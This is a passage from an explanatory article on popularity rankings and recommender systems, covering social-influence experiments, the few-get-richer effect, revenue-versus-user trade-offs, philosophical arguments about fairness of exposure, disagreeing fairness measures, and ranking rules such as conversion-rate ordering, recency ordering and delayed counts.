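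In markets with shared tastes, the Yellow quiz was easier for everyone. In markets with opposing tastes, Yellow suited people under 30 and Blue suited people over 50. For each kind of market, 199 people chose without seeing ratings. Another 420 chose in 14 markets of 30 people, half of them young and half old. They arrived one at a time in random order and saw how many earlier participants in their market had rated each quiz and the average rating. The main comparison, planned in advance, was between the last 15 people in each market and the people who saw no ratings.

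Where tastes were shared, ratings raised average earnings by £0.43, or 14%. Among people who took a quiz, the share who picked the easier one rose from 32% to 73%. The first 15 people in each market earned no more than people without ratings, so early ratings mainly helped later participants. The gain was probably larger than in most markets because ratings corrected an unusually large mistake. Without them, about two thirds of quiz takers chose Blue, the harder quiz, although the label revealed nothing about the questions.

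Where tastes were opposed, ratings lowered average earnings by £0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of £0.29, so a gain as large as the one with shared tastes is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The ratings still changed what people chose. Among the last 15 people, Yellow's share of quiz choices varied about twice as much between markets as it would have by chance, and the share was higher in markets where more of the first 15 people were young.

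For each additional star by which Yellow's rating exceeded Blue's, young people earned £0.77 more and older people earned an estimated £0.19 less. The difference between the two effects, £0.96, is statistically significant, but the loss to older people could easily be due to chance. The evidence that young people gained is therefore stronger than the evidence that older people lost. Bohren and colleagues had preregistered the comparison of average earnings but not this analysis.

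The problem was that the ratings combined the opinions of people who wanted different things. When participants with opposing tastes saw separate ratings from each age group, the last 15 of them earned £0.35 more than people who saw no ratings. Personal recommendations based on the performance of similar people did about as well. Such gains would be harder to achieve on real sites, whose operators rarely know which single characteristic divides their users. The experiment's effects may also be larger than usual because participants knew little else about the quizzes.

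### The few-get-richer effect

When tastes differ, a popularity ranking can also bring a class of items more clicks in total because the class contains fewer items, as Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) show in *The few-get-richer*.

Suppose a page lists 20 photos of cats and dogs. Of 100 visitors, 40 click only on dogs, 40 click only on cats, and 20 like both. If there are three dog photos and 17 cat photos, the dog lovers give each dog photo about 13 clicks, while the cat lovers give each cat photo only two or three. The dog photos therefore move to the top, where they also attract most of the clicks from the 20 visitors who like both. If there are 17 dog photos and three cat photos, the cat photos move to the top instead.

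In the model, each visitor splits their preference for a class equally among its items, and moving up one position multiplies an item's chance of a click by β. Visitors who like both classes give them equal weight, so with 17 cat photos and three dog photos, each dog photo has 17/3, or about 5.7, times the weight of a cat photo. A dog photo directly below a cat photo will overtake it if β is less than about 5.7.

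Germano and colleagues estimated from their experiment that β is about 1.22. At that value, visitors who like both choose a dog 83% of the time when three dog photos are at the top, and 17% of the time when 17 dog photos are at the bottom. In the example, dog photos get about 57 of the 100 clicks when there are three of them and about 43 when there are 17.

The effect depends partly on the assumption that visitors who like both cats and dogs first choose between the two and then pick a photo. If they picked any photo at random, the larger class would have an advantage that works against the effect.

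Germano and colleagues tested the prediction with 786 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in groups of about 100. Each person saw a list of 20 buttons for photos of cats and dogs and clicked one. The dogs always started at the bottom. Some groups saw a list that was continually reordered by clicks, while others saw a fixed list.

| Photos in the list | Dogs' share of clicks, ordered by popularity | Dogs' share of clicks, fixed order |
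|---|---|---|
| 3 dogs, 17 cats | 71% | 27% |
| 8 dogs, 12 cats | 76% | 40% |
| 12 dogs, 8 cats | 69% | 37% |
| 17 dogs, 3 cats | 53% | 44% |

With the popularity ranking, three dog photos attracted more clicks than 17 did. The share of dog lovers doesn't explain this difference, because 55% of each group called themselves dog people. The group shown eight dog photos had a larger share, about 65%, which may explain why its dog photos attracted the most clicks.

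The main weakness is that each row had only one popularity-ranked market, so early luck may have affected the figures.

The effect can help users by bringing a few relevant pages to the top of a long list of irrelevant ones, but it can also harm them by doing the same for a few pages of false news. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some unreliable news sites could increase the total traffic to those that remain.

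### Rankings for revenue, bookings or users

A site can also rank items to suit its own interests, which may conflict with those of its users. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022; revised March 2026) estimates the size of this conflict using hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013. In about 30% of searches, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, so the effect of position can be separated from that of the hotel itself. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a booking by about 0.10 percentage points, from an average of 0.27%. Cheaper hotels gained more, as did hotels that people tended to choose wherever they appeared.

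Greminger then built a model of how people scroll, open hotel pages and book, and used it to simulate different rankings. A ranking designed to benefit users was also a good way to maximise bookings, so it serves both aims in the table. All figures are changes relative to a random order.

| Outcome | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for users and bookings | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
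| Expedia's revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Benefit to each person who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

People who book get about three quarters as much benefit from the ranking designed for revenue as from the one designed for users. Placing expensive hotels at the top increases the commission on each booking but reduces the number of bookings, so a site that wants to maximise revenue still has to put hotels that people want near the top. Most people in the data don't book, so the average benefit per search is only 11 cents for the ranking designed for users and 8 cents for the one designed for revenue.

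Ranking hotels by quality alone would not be ideal for users either. If a good hotel looks unappealing in the list, few people open its page, so putting it first helps few users. Greminger's ranking for users therefore also accounts for how likely people are to click.

Two earlier studies of the same data found larger conflicts between revenue and users' interests. They used a model in which people see the whole list at once but need more effort to open the pages of hotels lower down. Greminger's model, in which people discover hotels by scrolling, more closely matches the fall in bookings down the list. That makes its results more believable, but they come from simulations that keep hotel prices fixed and leave out payments for sponsored positions. Such payments could give a site stronger reasons to promote hotels that users do not want.

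Users' and sites' interests can conflict more sharply when expensive items are no better than cheap ones, as with the overpriced copies in the British headphone experiment.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* provides a more direct comparison than Greminger's simulations, none of which ranks hotels by past popularity alone. In a large randomised experiment, an online retailer showed some customers the same ranking based on bestsellers and others personalised rankings. Personalisation made people search more and buy more. The study estimates that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit but still left consumers substantially better off than the bestseller ranking did. This shows that a popularity ranking can be worse for users than a personalised one, but not that it is worse than having no information about what others bought.

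### Losses to users and losses to makers

Ranking items in the wrong order can harm an item's maker far more than it harms users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 listeners try whichever of two songs is ranked first, and the other 100 try the second. The table shows what happens when the worse song is ranked first.

| Conversion rates of the two songs | Total downloads with the better song first | Total downloads with the worse song first | Fall in total downloads | Fall in the better song's downloads |
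|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 39% | 399 | 391 | 2% | 89% |
| 40% and 10% | 370 | 130 | 65% | 89% |

When the songs are nearly equal in quality, the mistake hardly affects listeners. The better song still loses 320 of its 360 downloads, but the worse one gains 312, so most of what one maker loses goes to the other. When the songs differ greatly, the maker of the better song loses just as much, but listeners also lose heavily.

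The models and experiments on lock-in suggest that undeserved leads last longest between items that are nearly equal. In a two-item market, users therefore usually lose least from the mistakes that last longest. In a long list, however, an item that nobody tries may be much better than the one at the top. In the simulation by Analytis and colleagues, shoppers with identical tastes were content with an item worth 1.35 on average, although the best one was worth about 2.5.

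Users can also lose in ways other than choosing a worse item over a better one. Salganik and Watts's inverted chart led people to try fewer songs, and the drawing experiment suggests that popularity signals may also affect which items get created.

Small changes in visibility may help makers of good items. In the simulations in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, more creators needed luck to get a fair outcome when reliance on popularity was heavier, and many had only about a 50% chance of one. Giving unpopular creators slightly more visibility improved the chances of most of the better creators, while slightly hurting the worst.

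## What makes the outcome unfair to items and their makers

If a site puts the slightly worse of two songs first, listeners hardly notice, but the maker of the better song may lose most of an audience. Many people would call this unfair to the maker. Their argument has three premises:

1. A site that ranks items distributes a valuable good: exposure, the attention an item can expect from the positions in which the site shows it.
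2. Makers of equally good items have equal claims to exposure.
3. A popularity ranking gives equally good items very unequal exposure, and accident decides which of them gets more.

If all three premises are true, the distribution is unfair. The parallel-worlds experiments support the third, at least for items of similar quality. The first two are moral claims that no experiment can establish. Someone who accepts all the facts may also reply that an accident is a fair lottery if every item had an equal chance.

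A song has no interests, so "unfair to an item" can only mean unfair to the person or company behind it. This matters when makers offer different numbers of items. If one label has 90 songs on a site and another has 10 equally good ones, equal exposure for every song gives the first label 90% of the attention. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose a method that can add up the scores of all a brand's products. They note that this gives bigger organisations more exposure, and they leave policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

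### Whether anyone is owed attention

Attention belongs to the people who give it, and no musician has a right to be heard. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point about money in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, he ends up much richer than anyone else. Nozick sees no injustice in this, because the fans gave their money freely. Listeners who play the top song give it their attention just as freely.

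Listeners do not choose the order in which a site lists songs. If the site swapped the positions of two equally good songs, their audiences would largely swap too, even though nobody's taste had changed. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) therefore treat exposure as a scarce resource that the ranking system allocates. Exposure largely determines whether an employer interviews a job applicant or a traveller rents a host's flat.

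Makers can also have equal claims without having a right to any particular amount of attention. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argues that fairness is comparative and requires claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A theatre owes nobody a free ticket, but if it gives free tickets to some volunteers, the others can reasonably ask why they got none. Fairness cannot be the only thing that matters, because on this view a site that shut down would treat all its sellers fairly by giving none of them anything.

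The strength of a maker's claim depends on what the maker has at stake. Singh and Joachims would give few rights to books in a library search, but more to job candidates. A claim also seems stronger when the maker has paid the site, as freelancers do on marketplaces that charge for each application. A critic who lists ten favourite albums owes nothing to the other albums. The objection therefore works against a general right to an audience, but not against the claim of sellers and workers to equal treatment by a site they depend on for income.

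### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Singh and Joachims define exposure with a formula:

exposure of item i = sum over all positions j of (probability that the site shows i in position j) × (share of users who examine position j)

Singh and Joachims measure an item's merit by its relevance, the probability that a user looking for that kind of item will find it relevant. Fairness of exposure requires every item to have the same ratio of exposure to relevance. They state the requirement for group averages, but a group can consist of a single item.

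Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.80 and item B has 0.79. Everyone examines the first position and 63% of users examine the second. If the site always puts A first, B gets 37% less exposure for about 1% less relevance. To make exposure proportional, the site must put A first with a probability p such that:

(0.63 + 0.37p) ÷ (1 − 0.37p) = 0.80 ÷ 0.79

The solution is p = 0.51. A then has an exposure of 0.82 and B has 0.81.

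De Pasquale and colleagues point out that ranking itself turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. Better predictions of relevance would not prevent this, because the site in this example already has the exact value of both numbers.

In the example, the proportional order serves users almost as well as the fixed order, which weakens the argument for keeping the fixed order because rankings exist to serve users. That argument draws on the probability ranking principle, long followed by engineers, under which they sort items from most to least relevant because that order is the most useful. The fixed order produces 1,298 relevant views per 1,000 users, and the proportional order produces 1,296. Switching to the proportional order therefore loses users about one relevant view in 700 and raises B's exposure by 29%.

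The reply is stronger when items differ in quality and few users look below the top. Suppose A's relevance is 0.80, B's is 0.40, and only 10% of users examine the second position. Exposure in proportion to relevance would put B first 30% of the time and reduce relevant views by 13%. Broome allows other considerations to outweigh fairness, and a loss of this size might do so. Users' interests can therefore justify a large gap in exposure between a good item and a poor one, but rarely a permanent gap between items of nearly equal quality.

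One list cannot give two equally good items the same position, so fairness has to be judged over a series of lists. Biega and colleagues' version, equity of attention, requires each item's total attention over time to be proportional to its total relevance. To measure unfairness, they convert the attention and relevance in each list into shares, total both shares for each item over all the lists, and sum the absolute differences between the two totals. With the first example's numbers, unfairness comes to 221 and keeps growing if the site shows A above B in 1,000 consecutive lists, but is about 6 if the site alternates them.

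Biega and colleagues applied this measure to Airbnb flats in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. The 1,728 listings in Geneva had similar ratings, so each deserved roughly 0.06% of the attention. The researchers assumed that attention halves with each position and stops after the fifth, which gives the top listing 52%. They did not observe how travellers read the page, but the gap would remain very large under any realistic pattern of attention.

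Exposure proportional to relevance is only one possible standard of fairness. If item A is twice as relevant as item B and gets twice the exposure, it gets four times the clicks, because twice as many people see it and each is twice as likely to click. Singh and Joachims also consider making clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance. For individual items, this would require equal exposure regardless of quality, which would be hard to defend on a site with many bad items.

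A weaker rule protects only the less relevant item. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a later method by Singh and Joachims which requires that if A is at least as relevant as B, A must not get more exposure per unit of relevance than B. This prevents a slightly better item from getting nearly all the exposure. But it allows a list that always puts the worse item first, so it cannot by itself detect lock-in. Such a method has to rely on its other aim, usefulness to users, to move the better item up.

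### Equal chances and equal results

Two identical songs that enter a new chart together have the same chance of coming out ahead. A defender of popularity rankings can therefore compare the chart to a lottery. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that any distribution of money resulting from a series of bets is fair if the players bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and no bet favours either side.

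Broome also defends lotteries, but only as second best, for indivisible goods. When two people have equal claims to such a good, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance of getting it. A site can divide exposure, however, by changing the order of items from one visitor to the next.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with two identical songs. All of them examine the song in the first position, and 63% also examine the one in the second. The site could toss a coin once and keep that order for everyone, so that 1,000 people examine one song and 630 examine the other. Or it could toss a coin for each visitor. Each song's expected exposure is 815 people under both methods, but with separate tosses, its actual exposure would be within 12 of that number about 95% of the time. A popularity ranking is closer to the single toss, because a few early downloads can determine what thousands of later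 visitors see. When a site can easily give equal items nearly equal results, giving them equal chances at the start does little to justify very unequal results.

Late entrants do not even have an equal chance. In Pólya's urn, where each new download goes to a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far, a newcomer's prospects depend on how many downloads the older song already has. In the table, the two songs are equally good and the newcomer starts with one download.

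| Older song's downloads when the newcomer enters | Newcomer's expected final share | Newcomer's chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |

The bet therefore favours the older song, which breaks one of Rawls's conditions. Real markets can break the others too. A freelancer who needs work may have little choice but to join the dominant site, where employers reply less often to people without a job history. Early success can also be bought, and De Pasquale and colleagues note that its rewards help explain why click farms exist.

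Not all newcomers to a site are to blame for arriving late. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) distinguishes option luck, the result of a gamble that someone deliberately accepted, from brute luck, the result of a risk that nobody chose to run. An established photographer who waited to see whether a site would succeed made a choice and may have to accept the consequences, but one who was still at school when the site opened made no such choice. The first sellers took a risk on an untested site and may deserve a reward for it, but that does not explain why the reward should keep growing with every later sale.

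The case for exposure in proportion to relevance does not depend on whether a singer deserves to have a good voice. This matters for a different objection, which is that such exposure may only replace one kind of luck with another, since Rawls himself argues that nobody deserves their natural gifts. Joel Feinberg argues in *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963) that people can deserve something only because of some fact about them or what they have done. The quality of a song gives the site a reason to show it because it is a fact about the maker's work, while three early clicks are a fact about the visitors who happened to make them.

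### When past clicks decide who has merit

Proportional exposure is only as fair as the measure of relevance it uses. If a site estimates relevance from raw clicks, it counts the effects of past luck as merit. The table uses items A and B again, with relevances of 0.80 and 0.79 and 63% of users examining the second position. It shows what happens if the site keeps one order for its first 1,000 visitors and then makes exposure as close to proportional to clicks as it can.

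| First item for the first 1,000 visitors | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | How often A comes first afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 498 | 100% |
| B | 504 | 790 | 1% |

If the ranking used the true relevances, A would come first 51% of the time in both cases. Instead, whichever item was on top stays there almost permanently. An auditor who used the same clicks to measure relevance would find the result almost perfectly fair.

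Two equally relevant items receive clicks in proportion to their past exposure, so any past distribution of exposure appears deserved. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) proposes correcting relevance estimates for the position in which users saw each item. In the example, dividing B's 498 clicks by the 630 people who examined it gives the correct estimate, 0.79.

The correction works only if engineers know accurately what share of users examine each position. If they believed that 70% of users examine the second position when 63% do, they would estimate B's relevance at 0.71. After starting in first place, A would then come first 67% of the time instead of 51%. Dividing by exposure also doesn't help if a high count has changed people's opinions, as it seems to have done for the science stories in Hogg and Lerman's experiment.

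Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, ask whether relevance can serve as a proxy for what an item deserves. Computer scientists developed the concept to make search results useful to searchers, and Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that fairness researchers adopted it mainly for convenience. For example, a job seeker benefits from being shown to employers who are likely to make an offer, while an employer may prefer to see people who will stay for years. A score based on the employer's interests may therefore differ from one based on the job seeker's.

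Balagopalan and colleagues propose that relevance scores should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable between items, and available for every item. In simulations with artificial and real data, scores inferred from clicks did not meet the last two criteria. Users give feedback mainly on the items at the top, so the site has no accurate scores for most of the others. Even scores that put items in the right order may not show whether one item is 1% or 50% better than another, which a site must know to make exposure proportional to relevance.

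Mansoury and colleagues found that popular items also tend to have the highest ratings, so replacing clicks with star ratings does not solve the problem. Paid judges could rate every item, but this is expensive, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to judge what another person would find relevant.

Another solution is to measure quality independently, as Music Lab did by showing some users the items in random order without counts. If a site suspects that its scores are biased but cannot correct them, Biega and colleagues suggest giving every item the same attention. They suggest the same for a list of election candidates, because the site should not decide who is more relevant.

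### Unfairness to groups

A ranking can treat individuals unfairly without favouring any group. If chance decides which of 100 equally good singers becomes a star, the other 99 have grounds for complaint, even though women and men may be equally common among the winners of many such contests. A ranking is unfair to a group when the group's members systematically get less exposure than they should.

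Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking them by relevance puts all the men above all the women. The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher, but under a standard formula for how attention declines down a list, their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, but these averages imply 45% less.

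The small initial difference may itself be unfair. Singh and Joachims point out that it could arise if 3% of employers were biased against women. The ranking would then greatly reduce women's exposure to all employers because a few were prejudiced.

Feedback can make the unfairness worse. Suppose employers contact every applicant they examine and find relevant. From this one list, the women get 35% of the contacts, although they would get 49% with equal exposure. If the site then uses raw contacts to measure relevance, the women appear about half as relevant as the men and stay at the bottom.

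Even a site that starts with equal exposure can drift towards this result. Suppose it divides exposure between the two groups in proportion to the contacts each got in the previous round. Contacts depend on both exposure and relevance, so each round multiplies the ratio of women's contacts to men's by 0.76 ÷ 0.79. Women get 49% of the contacts in the first round, 40% in the tenth and 13% in the fiftieth, even though the same 3% of employers are biased throughout. A site that counted all past contacts, not just the latest, would drift more slowly.

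If the site divided contacts by exposure, the women's share would stay at 49%. This would stop the feedback but not remove the original bias, because the biased employers would still lower the women's scores. Proportional exposure therefore cannot correct prejudice already in the measure of relevance.

A site could instead give both groups the same average exposure regardless of relevance, a rule that Singh and Joachims call demographic parity. In their example, this reduces the list's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%. But the rule would produce the same list even if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, in which case about every second applicant would be unsuitable. Demographic parity makes most sense when there is good reason to think the difference in scores comes from bias.

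Equal averages can also hide large differences within a group. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their method can balance exposure between men and women and still favour the first man over the third as steeply as before. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reports a similar problem for users rather than items. In one comparison, two groups received recommendations of similar average quality, with scores of 0.55 and 0.47. The Gini coefficient of recommendation quality was 0.04 between the groups but 0.45 between individual users.

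Fairness to individual items protects groups more than fairness to groups protects individual items. If every item's exposure is proportional to its relevance, then every group's total exposure is proportional to its total relevance. But this holds only for relevance as the site measures it, so bias in the relevance scores affects both.

### Fairness measures that disagree

Researchers have proposed many measures that express a recommender's fairness as a single number. Rampisela analysed the mathematics of the measures that concern individual items and tested them on real and artificial data. Many of these are hard to interpret, and some contradict each other.

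One problem with the Gini coefficient is that a site may be unable to reach 0, the fairest score. Suppose a site shows 10 items to each of 100 users and has 2,000 items to choose from. It has only 1,000 places to fill, so at least half the items get no exposure and the coefficient cannot fall below 0.5. A site that scores 0.5 may look very unfair even though it could not have done better. Rampisela corrects for this by rescaling the coefficient so that 0 stands for the fairest possible recommendations and 1 for the most unfair.

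Another measure gives the same site a perfect score whichever items it shows. It counts the items that receive at least their guaranteed share of places, which is the number of places divided by the number of items, rounded down. The site has fewer places than items, so that share is zero and every item counts as "satisfied", even if all 100 users see the same ten items. Rampisela advises against using the measure in such cases.

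Measures that work as intended can still differ in how much weight they give to inequality. In one of Rampisela's tests, a site has 10,000 items and shows ten to each of 1,000 users. At one stage, every user sees the same item in one of the ten places, and 9,000 different items fill the remaining places. The table gives the resulting scores.

| Measure | Score | Fairest possible score |
|---|---|---|
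| Share of items shown at least once | 0.90 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0 |
| Jain's index, which penalises very large shares heavily | 0.01 | 1 |

Nine items in ten get some exposure, but one gets 1,000 times as much as any other. The share of items shown and the Gini coefficient suggest a fairly equal site, while Jain's index is close to its worst value. Both assessments are defensible, but the share of items shown is the better measure for someone who worries mainly about makers whose items nobody sees, and Jain's index is better for someone who worries about superstars.

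These three measures ignore relevance, so they do not show whether the most visible items deserve their exposure. Other measures combine exposure and relevance, but their scores are even harder to compare. The table shows three of the combined measures for one recommender trained on film ratings. Each runs from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair).

| What the measure compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of films that do at least 10% worse than if the site drew the order at random | 0.93 |
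| Relevance at each position with users' expected interactions there | 0.23 |
| Each film's overall exposure with an ideal in which relevant films share exposure equally | 0.00 |

The top row fits the idea of a fair lottery because it compares the recommender with a random draw. The recommender is worse than that draw for 93% of films. But a random draw among thousands of films would give each one very little exposure, so many of these films lose almost none. The last score is close to zero largely because the formula squares each film's usually tiny difference and averages over thousands of films. Rampisela found that this measure gave scores near zero even for recommendations that were both irrelevant and very unequal.

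The combined measures also give conflicting results about which recommender is fairer. One group, which includes a measure much like that of Biega and colleagues, gives better scores mostly for accurate recommendations. Another measure, which compares items in pairs, often ranks the same recommenders in nearly the opposite order. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.43 to −0.93, where −1 would be a complete reversal. A company could therefore make its system look more or less fair by choosing a different measure.

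Rampisela recommends measuring exposure and relevance separately, and using the uncorrected exposure measures only to compare systems, not to judge how fair a single system is. Separate scores let a reader see whether a site made exposure more equal by showing people items they did not want. But if the relevance scores come from clicks that the site's own ranking produced, an undeserved lead can still look like merit.

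## Ranking rules that weaken the feedback, and their costs

A site can weaken the feedback between popularity and attention by changing how it orders items, which numbers it shows, or how it learns from clicks. These changes usually disadvantage users who would have been content with a popular item, or makers who already hold the best positions.

### Ordering by conversion rate

A high position does not necessarily raise an item's conversion rate, so a site that sorts by conversion rate stops rewarding items for having been near the top. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested this rule with 1,621 unpaid volunteers recruited through Google ads. Each volunteer saw a column of ten science stories, opened one, and decided whether to recommend it. The stories were press releases about discoveries on *Science*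 magazine's lists of top breakthroughs for 2013 and 2014.

The researchers compared four rules and ran four parallel worlds for each. Under two of the rules, a bar beside each story showed how many recommendations it had relative to the most recommended story.

| Order of the stories | Popularity bars | Gini coefficient | Top story's share of recommendations | Different winners in the four worlds |
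|---|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 0.57 | 50% | 4 |
| By conversion rate | Yes | 0.52 | 35% | 2 |
| By conversion rate | No | 0.45 | 27% | 3 |
| Random for each person | No | 0.35 | 19% | 4 |

Changing the order from popularity to conversion rate lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.05, and removing the bars lowered it by another 0.07. The change of order had a clearer effect on which stories won. In two of the popularity-ranked worlds, the first story that anyone recommended finished on top despite a low conversion rate. When stories were sorted by conversion rate with the bars visible, the winner was always one of the same two good stories. Random order also produced four different winners, but the leader was barely ahead of the rest.

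Unpredictability was significantly lower with the conversion-rate order and bars than with the popularity ranking (p < 0.01). It was not clearly higher than under the two rules without bars, but Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that confirming differences as small as those they saw would have required 16 to 50 worlds per rule.

The evidence for the gain in predictability is weaker than the p-value implies. Each world had only 93 to 108 people, and the test treated the six pairs of four worlds as independent observations. More importantly, the researchers calculated conversion rates from all 16 worlds together, so at any moment every world sorted by conversion rate had the same order, while each popularity-ranked world developed its own. Sharing an order makes worlds more alike even if the order is wrong.

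A real platform does not have 15 other copies of its market to learn from. A single world of this size would have had about ten readers per story, giving each story's conversion rate a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The conversion rates ranged only from about 35% to 50%, so data from one world could not have been used to tell the best stories from the worst. Pooling the data from all 16 worlds gave about 160 readers per story and a standard error of about four points. A large site can collect that many readers for its main items, but not for most of its other items.

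The rule also assumes that position and counts do not change people's judgement. Abeliuk and colleagues found no sign of such an effect, but they tested each story separately. With about 40 readers per story under each rule, they could easily have missed an effect of ten points.

### An efficient monopoly

*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* proves that, in the two-stage model, the best product ends up with the entire market if the site knows every product's quality, puts the best first and shows purchase counts.

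The proof starts from the chance that the next purchase goes to product i:

v_i × a_i × q_i ÷ (the sum of the same product over all items)

Here v_i and q_i are again visibility and conversion rate, and a_i is the product's purchases so far plus a starting value for the appeal of its name. This is a Pólya urn in which balls of some colours weigh more than others. Suppose song A converts 41% of the people who try it and song B converts 40%, and A is in the first position, which is twice as visible as the second. A ball for A weighs 0.82 and a ball for B weighs 0.40. When each song has half of the downloads, A gets the next one with probability 67%. When A has 67% of the downloads, that probability is 81%. A's chance of getting the next download always exceeds its current share, so its share keeps rising. By the time A has a million downloads, B will typically have around a thousand.

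Listeners gain very little from this. If all of them try A, 1,000 tries produce 410 downloads, compared with 405 if they split their tries evenly between A and B. B's maker loses nearly the whole market because B's download rate is one percentage point lower. The theorem also assumes that each product has the same quality for everyone, so it doesn't justify a monopoly where tastes differ.

In their earlier simulation, Abeliuk and colleagues also tried ranking songs to maximise expected downloads. This produced more downloads than a popularity ranking but more inequality. In one version, the best song had about ten times as many downloads as the others. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016) extends the theory to shoppers who can try several products before buying. The quality ranking keeps its advantages, but the popularity ranking usually improves more. This fits the Music Lab results,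 which were less unpredictable among the older listeners who tried more songs.

A site can avoid the monopoly by weakening the counts it displays. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) analyses a market where the signal is the number of purchases raised to a power r. When r is 0.5, for example, the site shows the square root of the count, so 100 purchases appear as 10. If r is below 1 and the order of the products stays fixed, each product's final share is proportional to:

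(v_i × q_i)^(1 ÷ (1 − r))

Early luck does not appear in this formula. The table applies it to two equally visible songs with conversion rates of 50% and 40%.

| Power r | Better song's final share | Worse song's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no counts) | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 61% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 (ordinary counts) | 100% | 0% |
| Above 1 | Typically 100% or 0%, depending on early luck | The rest |

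Showing the square root therefore gives the better song a moderate advantage and keeps the worse one in the market. But this result holds only if listeners respond in direct proportion to the number they see, which nobody in these studies tested with altered counts. Listeners who learn that 10 stands for 100 might convert it back.

### Moving the latest choice to the top

A site can also order items by how recently someone recommended them. A story with 500 votes then has no advantage over a story with five, except that new votes may return it to the top more often.

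In another two-item example, 45% of people prefer A, 55% prefer B, and the top slot doubles an item's odds of being chosen. A gets 62% of choices from the top slot and 29% from the second. Under a popularity ranking, A ends up on top permanently in 36% of histories. If the most recently chosen item always goes to the top instead, A's long-run share x satisfies x = 0.62x + 0.29(1 − x), so x is 43% in every history, close to the 45% who prefer A. The drawback is that A occupies the top slot 43% of the time although most people prefer B.

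Lerman and Hogg (2014) found the same trade-off in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*. They analysed votes from 1,518 paid participants on a list of 100 science stories. Participants never saw the vote counts. Some saw the stories in order of popularity, others saw the most recently voted-for stories first, and a control group saw them in random order. The popularity order almost stopped changing after the first 50 people. When the most recently voted-for stories came first, stories received votes roughly in proportion to their appeal, and inequality was only slightly higher than under random order.

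The recency rule also gave more repeatable results. Lerman and Hogg ran two worlds for each rule. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, a story's votes in one world reliably predicted its votes in the other under the recency rule, but not under the popularity ranking.

However, the recency rule put fewer good stories near the top. With the popularity ranking, most participants saw at least eight of the 20 most appealing stories in the first 20 places. With the recency rule, most saw fewer than eight, compared with about four under random order. A popularity ranking can therefore be better for the people using a list even when it is worse at measuring what they like.

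Lerman and Hogg discarded the votes of everyone who recommended more than 20 stories, which removed over 1,100 of the 2,643 people who finished the task. A working site may not be able to filter so strictly, and under this rule a careless vote moves a story to the top just as a careful one does. A maker with many friends willing to vote could keep returning an item to first place. The rule suits news better than a catalogue of songs. In *Content Kingmaker* (Wu, 2014), Lerman praises Twitter for the way it then moved newly retweeted posts to the top of followers' screens.

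### Hiding or delaying the counts

Lerman and Hogg's popularity ranking quickly stopped changing, even though participants saw no counts. Hiding the counts therefore removes their influence but not the feedback from an item's position in the ranking.

Hiding counts also makes users do more work. In their later experiment, Hogg and Lerman found that visible counts reduced the effort people spent evaluating stories without lowering the quality of their recommendations. For someone choosing among a hundred stories, saving that effort may matter more than whether two similar stories receive equal attention.

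A site can keep some of this benefit by hiding the counts only at first. Suppose two equally good songs are listed side by side and listeners follow the counts as in Pólya's urn. If the site shows the counts from the start, one song ends up with at least three quarters of the downloads in half of all histories. If it hides them for the first 100 downloads, each song ends up with between 36% and 64% of the downloads in about 95% of histories.

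Delay helps less when the site also sorts the list. In the 45/55 example, if the first 100 people see the two items in random order and the site sorts them by popularity afterwards, the chance that the worse item ends up on top permanently falls from 36% to about 17%. A longer delay would lower this chance further, but more people would have to choose without help from earlier users.

### Reserving places for untested items

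None of these rules helps an item that nobody has tried. A site can reserve some positions for new items, so that they are seen without earlier success, and collect enough evidence to judge them.

Suppose a site's current best song has a conversion rate of 40%. One new song in ten has a rate of 60%, and the other nine have 20%, but the site cannot tell them apart in advance. It tests each new song on 20 listeners. If it accepts songs with nine or more downloads, it rejects about 6% of the good ones and accepts about 1% of the bad ones.

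An average new song has a conversion rate of 24%, so each test loses 20 × (0.40 − 0.24) = 3.2 downloads. Finding one good song takes ten tests on average, which lose 32 downloads in total. The good song then gets an extra 0.2 downloads per listener, which makes up for this loss after 160 listeners.

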